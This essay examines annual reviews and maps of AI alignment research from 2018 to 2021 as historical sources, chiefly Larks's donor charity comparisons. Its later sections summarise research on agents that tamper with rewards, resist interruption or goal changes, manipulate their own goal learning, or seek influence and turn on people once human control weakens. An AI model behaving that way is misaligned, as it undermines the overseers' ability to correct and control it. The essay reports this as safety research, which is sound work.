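# Annual Reviews and Landscape Maps of AI Alignment Research, 2018–2021, as Historical Sources

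## The documents and the organisations they describe

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Around 2018, many researchers in the field called it "AI safety". Most of them worried less about the software of the time than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task. In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Rohin Shah (2020) summarised the argument that the field broadly accepted in three steps: superhuman agents need not treat humans well, just as humans need not treat gorillas well; people should have a good technical reason to expect that such agents will do so; and nobody yet had such a reason.

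Between 2016 and 2021 a few writers tried to describe who was doing alignment research, what they had produced and how it all fitted together. Some wrote for donors, others for newcomers or fellow researchers. Their accounts are useful to historians partly because there were so few. As late as August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland complained in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment, though they then listed six earlier overviews.

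### A small field that was hard to follow

*Timeline of AI safety*, a web chronology that runs from seventeenth-century golem stories to the 2020s, dates the founding of the first dedicated organisations to between 2000 and 2012 and the subject's move into the mainstream to after 2013. By 2018 the field had regular grants, a weekly newsletter (Shah sent the first issue in April of that year) and its own forum, but no journal where a reader could find the year's work.

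Researchers put manuscripts on arXiv, an open server for unreviewed papers. They also presented papers at conferences, wrote for philosophy and policy journals, and argued at length in blog posts on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and, from July 2018, the Alignment Forum. Shah estimated that he had about 500 articles to choose from for his review, and he usually linked to the blog post even when there was a formal paper. The organisation AI Impacts split much of its research between a blog and a large wiki.

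For *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel asked 17 organisations for lists of their papers ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale). Almost all replied, but many had incomplete records of their older work. New papers also took time to reach an organisation's management, so the most recent year was always the least complete.

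Small donors had the most difficulty choosing between a mathematics institute, a university centre and a web-based forecasting project. Many came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give money where it does the most good. Large funders could hire or consult experts. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million in October 2017, one of its stated reasons was a very positive review of the institute's paper "Logical Induction" by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. A donor with a thousand dollars to give had no such reviewer and probably could not follow the paper.

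### The organisations

Ten groups recur in the documents. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to create a "friendly" AI. By 2018 its staff, under Nate Soares, mostly did mathematical research on how to reason about agents and goals, and from November of that year they kept most new results private.

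Three groups belonged to universities. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford started in 2005 and worked on technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge started in July 2013 and studied threats to human survival, including AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Much of its research was on machines that infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

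OpenAI and DeepMind developed advanced AI and had their own safety teams. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, announced itself as a non-profit in December 2015 and added a "capped-profit" company in March 2019. Its safety researchers looked for ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its safety team became known for, among other things, AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments that test whether a learning program has particular safety flaws.

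The others were small non-profits. Ought, in San Francisco, launched in 2018 and experimented with splitting hard questions into pieces that people or machines could answer separately. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts as a website in August 2014. It received its funding through MIRI and studied how soon and how abruptly advanced AI might arrive. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 to study several kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), founded in July 2013, concentrated on futures with suffering on a vast scale.

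Some organisations' names and founding dates differ between documents. Riedel and Deibel's database lists FRI under its later name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), so a search for the old name will miss it. FHI's programme on the governance of AI, which began in late 2017, later became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Larsen and Lifland date MIRI's founding to "approximately 2005", five years after the date in *Timeline of AI safety*.

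People also moved between organisations. Christiano helped to start AI Impacts, worked on safety at OpenAI, left in January 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. An organisation's name may therefore refer to rather different people in a review of 2018 and a review of 2020.

### Five kinds of document

The best-known series is by Larks, a pseudonymous author who published a survey every December from 2016 to 2021. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks (2019) compared the work to GiveWell's evaluation of global health charities and to a securities analyst's job. The introduction to *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* gives the same purpose. Donor reviews of this kind discuss each organisation's research alongside its finances.

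Topic surveys are organised by research problem. Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter wrote one for an academic readership in 2018, and Shah's review of 2018–19 is another. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, produced something similar on its AI Alignment Podcast, which began in April 2018. A year later, Lucas Perry interviewed Shah in two episodes that went through the main research agendas.

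A landscape map is a diagram or structured outline of how problems, approaches or assumptions relate. FLI mapped research topics. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Shah mapped the hypotheses on which researchers disagreed, and Christiano gave a talk that divided the alignment problem into parts. Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) maps the field in prose, and drew on about 70 hours of work and comments from more than 30 people.

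Organisations also described themselves in annual reviews and strategy posts. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* is an early example, and Soares's November 2018 update on MIRI's work is probably the most consequential. The last kind of document is the bibliographic database, and Riedel and Deibel's is the only one here.

| Kind | Source | Date | Unit of description | Intended reader | Purpose |
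|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor review | Larks, six editions | 13 Dec 2016; 20 Dec 2017; 17 Dec 2018; 18 Dec 2019; 21 Dec 2020; 23 Dec 2021 | Organisation | Potential donors | Compare research output with budgets |
| Topic survey | Everitt, Lea and Hutter | May 2018 | Research problem | Academics new to the subject | Introduce the problems and collect references |
| Topic survey | Shah | January 2020 | Research problem and argument | People willing to study the ideas | Explain what researchers had argued |
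| Topic survey (spoken) | FLI podcasts | From 4 April 2018; Shah's overview on 11 and 25 April 2019 | Research agenda, in Shah's episodes | Interested listeners | Explain the research through interviews |
| Landscape map | FLI map | Uncertain | Research topic | Researchers and newcomers | Show how topics connect |
| Landscape map | Cottier and Shah | 2019 | Hypothesis | Researchers | Locate disagreements |
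| Landscape map | Christiano's talk | 2019 | Part of the alignment problem | Effective altruists | Show where each line of work fits |
| Landscape map | Nanda | 15 December 2021 | Research motivation and approach | People who see why alignment might matter | Explain what researchers do and why |
| Organisation's own report | Future of Humanity Institute; MIRI's update | Review of 2016; 22 November 2018 | The organisation's own work | Supporters, funders and possible recruits | Report progress and plans |
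| Bibliographic database | Riedel and Deibel | Late 2020 | Individual paper | Donors and future reviewers | Help assess organisations; supply a base for later surveys |

Some of the dates are more secure than others. Those for Larks's editions, the other topic surveys, the podcasts and MIRI's update come from *Timeline of AI safety*. Its compilers worked from the original posts but made at least one mistake, garbling the name of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which published Everitt, Lea and Hutter's survey. Nanda's date is that of a forum post that links to his original. Riedel and Deibel's post can be dated only from its contents. It links to AI Impacts' review of 2020 and describes an article from that year as new, so it probably appeared in the last weeks of 2020 or very soon after.

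Titles can also mislead. Shah reviewed the work of 2019 and added some items from 2018, but the "2018-19" in his title suggests that he covered both years equally.

### Why purpose matters to a historian

Each kind of document presents the same piece of research differently. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two copies of a system argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped that each side would expose the other's false claims. A donor review lists this work under OpenAI, because donors are deciding which group to fund. Shah explained it alongside another proposal for supervising very capable systems and mentioned neither OpenAI nor the three authors. A bibliographic database has a row for it with a year, publication type, affiliation and citation count.

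Shah deliberately left out names so that readers would judge the arguments by the ideas in them and not by their trust in whoever had written the post. That was sensible for readers who wanted to learn the subject, but his text alone is nearly useless for finding out what CHAI or DeepMind did in 2019. A donor review ties each paper to an institution and a budget, but it can break up an argument that ran for months between people at three organisations.

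The writers' purposes also affected what they left out. Shah mostly omitted papers whose main result was a better score on some measure. He called such papers "obviously important" but thought there was little to say about them in a yearly review. Riedel and Deibel wanted to support researchers motivated by a concern for transformative AI and help them find one another, so they excluded any paper that would probably have been written without that concern. Their database therefore cannot show how much work machine learning researchers as a whole did on, say, the reliability of image classifiers. A historian who finds a gap in one of these documents should consider the writer's purpose before concluding that nobody was doing the research.

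Organisations' own reports need a different sort of caution. The Future of Humanity Institute told readers of its 2016 review that it had grown by a third and was becoming "more highly focused, scalable and even more impactful". The institute was in a position to know its growth, which can be checked, but the quoted description is self-promotion aimed at its supporters. The outside surveys were not wholly independent of such organisations either. Shah worked at CHAI when he wrote his, Christiano worked at OpenAI, and Nanda had just joined Anthropic, though he had written his overview before he started and said that it gave only his own views.

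Still, nearly all of these texts are valuable as contemporary records, written without knowledge of what came later. Larks's 2020 edition appeared on 21 December 2020. In that month and the next, Amodei, Christiano and several other safety researchers announced that they were leaving OpenAI, and in May 2021 the public learned of Anthropic, which Amodei and many of the others had founded. Anyone writing about OpenAI's safety work after that would find it hard not to make the split the main subject. An earlier account records what a careful observer could see at the time, including people and projects that later histories may have no reason to mention.

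*Timeline of AI safety*, by contrast, includes hindsight. Its entry for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from June 2016, notes that the paper became a landmark and that many of its authors later did safety work at OpenAI. This information helps readers today, but a donor in the summer of 2016 could not have had it.

Even a contemporary record can change later. Riedel and Deibel dated a manuscript by its first appearance, then changed the date once a journal published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, had been available since at least 2017, but its date became 2020 after journal publication. Under that rule, an update to the database can lower the number of papers for a past year, so a historian who cites a figure needs to say which snapshot it came from.

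## How the annual charity comparison was compiled

Larks wrote the annual comparison largely alone, in his spare time while working in finance. The 2018 edition is the best one to examine because it drew on far more research than the first two and because Larks explained in the comments below it how he had found the papers.

### Which year a paper belongs to

A review that comes out in mid-December misses the end of the year, so Larks shifted his year by a month. For the 2018 edition he tried to add papers from December 2017, though he was not sure he had caught them all. He had done the same in 2016 and 2017. In 2021 he gave exact limits of 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Anyone who wants an organisation's output by calendar year therefore has to look for December papers in the following year's edition.

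Larks did not apply the date limits strictly. He reviewed DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds in the 2018 edition even though his source list dates it to 28 November 2017, three days too early. He also included a May 2017 paper on corrupted reward signals because he thought he had missed it the year before. A survey of emerging issues in biological engineering, by a team that included CSER researchers, came out in November 2017 but appeared in neither the 2017 nor the 2018 edition.

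The dates in the source list also need care. Larks dated "Safe Uses of AI Oracles", by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, to 5 June 2018, but the manuscript had been on arXiv since November 2017, so he probably took the date of a later revision. A few dates are impossible. Shah's newsletter and a forecasting model by a small research group called the Median Group are both dated 10 July 1905, which is what a spreadsheet displays when it treats the number 2018 as a date. FLI's map of research topics is dated "1900-01-00", the equivalent for an empty cell. Larks evidently kept his references in a spreadsheet and had no date for the map.

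### How Larks found the papers

One reader of the 2018 edition asked how Larks kept up with new work, especially by academics outside the usual organisations. He replied that he had no great system, but that he did seven things:

- looked at the organisations' websites;
- followed citations backwards, especially from very recent papers;
- checked the personal websites of some key authors;
- used the "cited by" link in Google Scholar for important papers such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety";
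- asked organisations what else he should read;
- came across things by chance on Facebook, Twitter and elsewhere;
- read Shah's Alignment Newsletter.

Most of these methods start from an organisation, author or paper that Larks already knew. They would reliably find the next paper from CHAI, but would be much worse at finding someone who worked alone, cited none of the usual papers and had no contacts in the field. The "cited by" search helped, since it could lead to university groups with no connection to the charities. In 2017 Larks noted that about 95 papers had addressed the problems in "Concrete Problems", the sort of figure such a search would give.

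Larks asked organisations for their papers partly because many of their websites were out of date. In 2017 he urged CHAI to keep its site more current and suspected that CSER's publications page was incomplete. In 2018 he complained that organisations went to the trouble of doing research and then failed to upload it.

Their replies varied. CHAI sent Larks detailed accounts. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford group of mostly philosophers, sent abstracts of unfinished papers. FHI did not answer his emails about donations, and the contact address on the Median Group's website did not work. Larks therefore knew much more about some groups than others, for reasons that had little to do with their research.

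### What went in and what stayed out

Larks's main rule was to review papers rather than outreach. Papers were easier to measure, and he could not work out whom to credit for the growing public interest in AI safety. He also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work was the way to persuade them.

However, Larks was more willing to count informal work in 2018 than in 2017, which makes MIRI's entries for the two years hard to compare. In 2017 MIRI pointed him to results on its online research forum as some of its main achievements of the year. Larks took them as a sign that MIRI was still doing research, but said he would wait until they were on arXiv before reviewing them. He admitted that MIRI would look much more productive to anyone who disagreed with this approach. In 2018 he reviewed blog posts by MIRI and CHAI, OpenAI's charter, a DeepMind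 researcher's spreadsheet of 45 cases in which AI systems had met their stated goals in ways nobody wanted, and a CSER project that added superintelligence to the computer game Civilization V. His introduction still said that he focused on papers.

Larks gave priority to organisations that could use donations. He left other work until later, and never reviewed some of it. For example, he wrote only a sentence on Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on the theory of learning, calling it a worthy contribution that he had not had time to read properly. When a reader asked about *Distill*, an online journal known for work on what happens inside neural networks, Larks said that he had no principled reason for leaving it out, but that it was not really his field and he had run out of time.

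OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups, got sections in 2018, even though Larks thought small donors could do little for them. He had given OpenAI two sentences in 2016 and hoped to write more the next year, but the longer section came only in 2018. CHAI got a brief survey in 2017 because it was not looking for money, then ten separate summaries in 2018. The length of the OpenAI and CHAI entries therefore reflects Larks's attention more than either group's growth.

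This problem persisted in 2021, when Larks warned that he was understating CHAI's output more than any other organisation's. He could cover all the work of a small organisation that produced a single report, but CHAI's output was so large that he could only pick the papers that interested him most.

He also mentioned work on other threats to human survival, except climate change, which he thought already had plenty of attention. He did not want to support work on driverless cars, unemployment or biased algorithms unless it had some direct bearing on AGI. Even so, he reviewed the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey about whom a driverless car should save, and thought it excellent.

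Larks mostly kept quiet about bad papers. He was uneasy about this, since it left each reader to discover the bad work separately, but he did not want to break the convention on his own. If the 2018 edition does not discuss a paper, Larks may have thought it poor or off the subject, or he may never have seen it. The source list sometimes shows that he knew of a paper he did not discuss, such as "The Virtuous Machine", a paper on machine ethics by Nicolas Berberich and Klaus Diepold.

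### The form of an entry

CHAI's 2018 entry has all the standard parts. Larks began with a short description of the centre. He said it had produced a lot of interesting work and was more applied than MIRI or FHI, but also worked on AI questions unrelated to human survival, which he generally thought less important.

The ten summaries came next. In each, Larks named the authors and the work, explained the main idea and usually gave an opinion. The summaries are very uneven. Larks gave one sentence to a paper on AI systems that share control with a person and stop that person from doing anything disastrous. He wrote a long paragraph about a paper that compared AI alignment with the economics of incomplete contracts, and admitted that he had not really understood some of the economics and had not had time to look into it. When people from another group had also worked on a paper, he said so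 in a stock sentence.

After the summaries, he listed without comment other papers that CHAI researchers had co-authored. He then briefly described the centre's budget and reserves and gave a link for donations.

Larks covered some groups only briefly. He wrote two sentences about Convergence Analysis, a new strategy group with no track record, and said he had not had time to look at FLI in detail. He put his donation decisions at the end of the review in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

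By 2021, small errors had appeared in the templated text. In CHAI's own section, the stock sentence about co-authors from other groups lists CHAI as one of them. The section on the Centre for the Governance of AI cites a survey about where AI researchers want to live and work but doesn't summarize it. These errors are harmless, but they suggest that Larks assembled the text from a database and in a hurry.

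### Checks before and after publication

Before publishing the 2018 edition, Larks sent draft sections to representatives of ten organisations: MIRI, FHI, CHAI, CSER, GCRI, GPI, Ought, AI Impacts, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's parent body. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain are not on his list, so they apparently did not get the same chance to correct mistakes.

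The review includes some of what the organisations told him. Ought asked him to mention that it had applied for another Open Philanthropy grant and expected to need more money even if it got one. The Effective Altruism Foundation explained that its website gave the wrong idea of its structure, and that nearly all its work was now FRI's. Both details are useful, though an organisation hoping for donations has an interest in how it appears. GCRI also told him things that he could not disclose and that might have affected his conclusions, so nobody can fully reconstruct his reasoning from the published review.

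Although Larks had shown people drafts, BERI asked Larks to remove its section after publication, and CSER's director posted a list of fourteen more publications in the comments.

Larks also had help from individual readers. Greg Lewis and some anonymous reviewers looked over the 2018 edition. Jess Riedel had commented on drafts in 2016 and 2017, at least three years before he and Angelica Deibel released their database, so there was some contact between the people behind the two main attempts to record the field's output.

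Larks checked the research itself much less. He said that he had not generally checked the proofs and that he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He also admitted that he had not really followed the mathematics of one MIRI paper in 2016 or understood another in 2017, and in 2018 he said he had a weaker grasp of Ought's work than of other groups'. His summaries are good evidence of what a well-informed outsider took from a paper at the time, but they do little to confirm that its results were right.

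Larks kept correcting the text after publishing it. He added AI Impacts to the first edition the day after it appeared, and he corrected Dario Amodei's affiliation and some figures for CSER within four days of publishing the second. A reader of the 2018 edition told him that the link to CHAI's series of posts on value learning was wrong, and Larks replied that he had fixed it, but the source list still gives the URL for a different series, by MIRI. A historian who needs to know exactly what donors read in December 2018 would do better to look for an archived copy.

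### Friends and conflicts of interest

In 2018, Larks disclosed that he had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had volunteered briefly for the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, and had once applied for a job at FHI. He had friends at ten of the organisations he covered, including MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He reported no romantic ties, and no financial ties other than his donations.

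He also named the groups where he had no real friends, among them GCRI, FRI and Google Brain. He suggested that readers worried about bias give these more weight, though he knew less about them at first hand. This disclosure is helpful because readers can use it. He still warmly praised GCRI for producing so much on a small budget.

Larks set himself a high standard on conflicts of interest. In the first edition he criticised Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, finding the review's disclosures "painful to read", and wrote that analysts should not normally live with the people they assess or date their colleagues. By 2021 he had accumulated too many conflicts to meet this standard, and another ethical obligation prevented him from making some of them public. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict over any organisation in the review. This was honest, but historians cannot tell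 from it which of the 2021 judgements a conflict may have affected.

### Six editions compared

| Edition | Research covered | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 and December 2015 | First edition, with about 65 items in the source list |
| 2017 | 2017 and December 2016 | Six main organisation sections; FHI asked to be left out, so Larks only mentioned a few of its papers |
| 2018 | 2018 and December 2017 | Eighteen organisation sections, including BERI's; more than 130 sources; longer discussion of method |
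| 2019 | 2019 | A topic tag for each paper and advice on which parts to read |
| 2020 | 2020 | Tags kept; method section largely unchanged |
| 2021 | 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021 | Separate section for the Centre for the Governance of AI; general warning about conflicts of interest |

The series is awkward to cite from the start, because the first edition covered research from 2016 but had "2017" in its title. For that edition, Larks planned to judge FLI by the research its grants had funded, and he read more than 26 of the resulting papers. He then decided that this was the wrong way to think about FLI, whose main achievement, in his view, was building agreement among AI researchers.

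Larks explained in that edition why he arranged everything by organisation, even though a donor who admired a paper could in principle give money to its author. He wanted to hold institutions accountable, and he thought good researchers would probably find a job somewhere whichever institution got the money. The later editions kept this arrangement.

The review grew most in 2018, when its source list roughly doubled and the number of organisation sections tripled. The field was growing, but Larks was also, by his own account, reading more widely. By then the review was too long for most people to read in full. Larks still asked readers in 2018 not to skip straight to the conclusions, but in 2019 he advised against reading the whole review and added the tags so that people could search for a topic.

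These tags are a poor record of how research interests shifted. Larks called them "un-scientifically-chosen" and advised readers to try more than one. There were 19 in 2019 and 21 in 2021, and only six appear in both lists: agent foundations, amplification, forecasting, overview, short-term and strategy. By 2021 Larks had dropped "politics" and added "policy", along with a tag for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The interpretability tag could reflect a real change in the field, or Larks may previously have filed such papers under something else.

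### The end of the series

When Larks first compiled the comparison in 2016, he called it a very big undertaking and wished someone else would do it. He hoped it would go faster the second time, and it did, but his job left him less time for it. In 2018 he blamed the gaps on procrastination, a computer game and a new post at a hedge fund. The following year he apologised for cutting corners, which he blamed on his job, another project related to funding existential risk work, "the miracle of life" and, again, computer games.

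In late 2017 a reader pointed out that the first edition of the comparison was tied for the most upvoted post ever on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2018 edition won a prize from the forum, partly for its disclosures and hidden conclusions. *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* describes its writer as "deeply impressed" by the volume of the work.

Criticism that might have changed the method was less common in the comments, but in 2018 one reader persuaded Larks that he had been unfair to charities that wanted more than a year's reserves. Much of the rest was thanks, small corrections or additions from people whose organisations he had reviewed.

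In a later comment, Larks said he ended the series after 2021 because of the amount of work it took and the lack of feedback.

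## What the reviews credit to each organisation, 2018 to 2021

Larks credited a piece of work to an organisation by summarising it in that organisation's section. The table follows his placement even where it is debatable, and includes only the main works. A year without a row does not mean the organisation produced nothing.

| Organisation | Edition | Main works credited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | "Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts"; "AI Safety via Debate"; OpenAI Charter; "AI and Compute" |
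| OpenAI | 2019 | "What Failure Looks Like"; "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists"; "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" |
| DeepMind | 2018 | AI Safety Gridworlds; relative reachability; "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling"; "Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari" |
| DeepMind | 2019 | Reward tampering; two papers on causal influence diagrams; "Rigorous Agent Evaluation" |
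| CHAI | 2018 | "Active Inverse Reward Design"; value learning sequence; Alignment Newsletter |
| CHAI | 2019 | Learning human biases; "Conservative Agency"; "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World"; *Human Compatible* |
| CHAI | 2021 | "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"; BASALT competition; "Clusterability in Neural Networks" |
| FHI | 2018 | Indifference methods; impossibility of deducing preferences; "AI Governance: A Research Agenda"; report on malicious uses of AI |
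| FHI | 2019 | "Reframing Superintelligence"; test of quantilization; Armstrong's research agenda |
| FHI | 2020 | *The Precipice*; "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour"; "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online"; "The Windfall Clause" |
| FHI | 2021 | "Truthful AI"; "TruthfulQA"; "Fully General Online Imitation Learning" |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2021 | "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"; survey of machine learning researchers; study of the Baruch Plan |
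| MIRI | 2018 | "Embedded Agency"; "The Rocket Alignment Problem" |
| MIRI | 2019 | "Risks from Learned Optimization"; "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" |
| CSER | 2018 | Papers on scientific creativity and existential risk; Civilization V project |
| CSER | 2019 | "Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures"; papers on ethics and disaster policy |
| GCRI | 2018 | "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization"; two models of nuclear war; two papers on superintelligence scepticism and misinformation |
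| GCRI | 2019 | "Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks" |
| Ought | 2018 | "Factored Cognition"; "Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning" |
| Ought | 2019 | Project ideas for amplification; list of open problems |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | Likelihood of discontinuous progress; "Human Level Hardware Timeline"; "Interpreting AI Compute Trends" |
| AI Impacts | 2019 | Historical economic growth; comparison of AlphaStar with human players |

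### OpenAI and DeepMind

In 2018 the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were working on much the same problem. People can train a system to do what they want only if they can tell whether it has done so, and this is harder to judge for more difficult tasks.

At OpenAI, Christiano's proposal was iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. Researchers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with the improved system. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei set out one version in "Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts". They tested it only on algorithmic problems, and Larks would have liked an example with a person taking part. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried a simple version of their debate proposal on images of handwritten digits.

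Larks also credited OpenAI with two documents that were not about alignment methods. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI also said it expected to publish less. In "AI and Compute", Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computing power used for the largest AI projects was doubling every three to four months. Larks thought this was relevant to how soon advanced AI might arrive.

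DeepMind released the Gridworlds environments for other researchers to use. They test, among other things, whether an agent resists interruption and whether it exploits flaws in its reward. But Larks found that only one of the papers citing Gridworlds in the following year had used the environments.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind did use them, to test a measure of side effects called relative reachability. A robot that fetches a cup should not smash a vase on the way, but its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone. The measure instead penalises an agent for making any possible state of the world harder to reach. Smashing the vase incurs a penalty because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

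DeepMind's main agenda that year was reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues described in November. One part of the system learns from people's feedback what they want and supplies the reward that trains the agent. When people cannot judge a task unaided, smaller agents are first trained to help them. Larks saw a resemblance to Christiano's ideas and thought the main news was that DeepMind's safety team had decided to concentrate on this approach.

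The 2019 entries were less about new training methods. Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" described two ways AI could go wrong without a single self-improving machine suddenly taking over. In one, AI systems get better at pursuing easily measured goals, while people gradually lose the ability to get what they actually want. In the other, systems that seek influence behave well until some catastrophe weakens human control, then act against people. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that alignment researchers needed help from social scientists because methods such as debate depend on human judgement. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to work out the rules.

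The OpenAI entry also covered GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld because it feared misuse. Larks doubted that the model could do much harm, but he thought the decision was a noble attempt to get researchers talking about when to release their work.

At DeepMind, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter studied reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever determines its reward instead of doing its job. They used causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, information and reward affect one another. Researchers can use these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to observe or to control. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues looked for rare but catastrophic failures by studying earlier versions of an agent, which fail more often, so it takes fewer tests to find a failure.

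OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences is hard to find in these entries. The one paper on it that Larks summarised in 2018, about Atari games, is in DeepMind's section. In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", which applied the approach to text. Larks summarised four works in that year's OpenAI section but not this one. Developers later used the technique heavily in their language models, so a historian relying on the OpenAI entry would miss an important early step.

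### CHAI and FHI

CHAI researchers mostly tried to have machines learn what people want, since programmers are bad at writing it down. In "Active Inverse Reward Design", Sören Mindermann, Shah and colleagues treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence of the designer's wishes rather than as a final instruction. The system asks the designer questions about what it is still unsure of. The value learning sequence, a series of posts edited by Shah, explained why the problem is hard even in theory and why imitating people is not enough.

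FHI's Stuart Armstrong took a more pessimistic approach. He and Xavier O'Rourke developed indifference methods, which adjust an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event, such as someone changing its goals. He and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone isn't enough to deduce a person's preferences if the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

In that argument, a person has preferences R and a way of planning p, which together produce behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. A second person has exactly the opposite preferences, −R, and always plans as badly as possible for them, −p. Because (−p)(−R) = π, the two people behave identically, and observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, since some of the absurd ones are very simple. They suggested building in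 assumptions about people, for example that people's statements about their own values tend to be true.

CHAI researchers made progress anyway. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy and colleagues watched people do a task with a known goal, worked out what the people wrongly believed about it, and used this to infer their goals on a new task. They tried the method on 12 people. In 2019 Shah and colleagues reported that a system in a small simulated world could learn a person's biases and preferences together, provided it assumed the person was fairly close to rational. Larks pointed out the connection to Armstrong and Mindermann in both years, but a reader who looks up only CHAI or only FHI will miss the other organisation's part of the exchange.

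CHAI's other work of 2019 included "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", which argued that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine can learn their preferences from those surroundings. David Lindner and colleagues extended this in 2021 to settings with more realistic physics. Alex Turner and colleagues' "Conservative Agency" gave an agent many randomly chosen goals in addition to its real one and discouraged it from actions that would affect its ability to achieve the random goals.

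CHAI's section was broader by 2021. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues updated the list of research topics in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Daniel Filan and colleagues found that trained neural networks divide into clusters of closely connected neurons more than random networks do, and this clustering might make trained networks easier to understand. Shah and colleagues launched BASALT, a competition in which AI systems carry out vague Minecraft tasks, such as building an attractive waterfall, and people judge the results.

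FHI's work was more varied. In 2018 Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" introduced newcomers to the political and institutional questions raised by AI, from present-day systems to AGI. The following year, Eric Drexler argued in "Reframing Superintelligence" that very capable AI might arrive as many specialised services rather than as a single agent with its own goals. Ryan Carey tested quantilization, a technique that stops an agent from pursuing an imperfect measure of success too hard. It usually helped, but sometimes did worse than imitating people.

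FHI's 2020 section included Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future that put the risk from AGI at about 10% over the next century. It also included a proposal for AI companies to promise humanity a share of any enormous profits, and work by Armstrong and colleagues showing how an agent that is still learning its goals might manipulate the learning process. Truthfulness was a new theme in the 2021 section. Owain Evans and colleagues discussed what standards of truth society should set for AI systems, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested language models on questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. The more advanced models gave more false answers because they were better at imitating what people write.

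### MIRI and the smaller groups

MIRI published little in 2018 because of its new disclosure policy. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's "Embedded Agency" was written mostly for people who had not read MIRI's earlier work, and explained the problems of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" defended this kind of indirect research through an imaginary dialogue.

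The 2019 section included "Risks from Learned Optimization", one of the most important papers of the period. In it, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one its designers trained it for. The usual comparison is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things. Larks placed the paper under MIRI, labelled it "Agent Foundations" and noted that it also had authors from FHI and OpenAI.

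In 2018, Adrian Currie of CSER argued that scientific institutions encourage cautious work, but that threats to human survival call for more creativity. The 2019 section on CSER included work on topics as different as how to introduce people to the future of AI and debts after the 2011 Japanese earthquake. GCRI's work was similarly varied. Baum and his co-authors described possible long-term courses for civilisation, modelled the likelihood and effects of nuclear war, and considered how people might use scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation.

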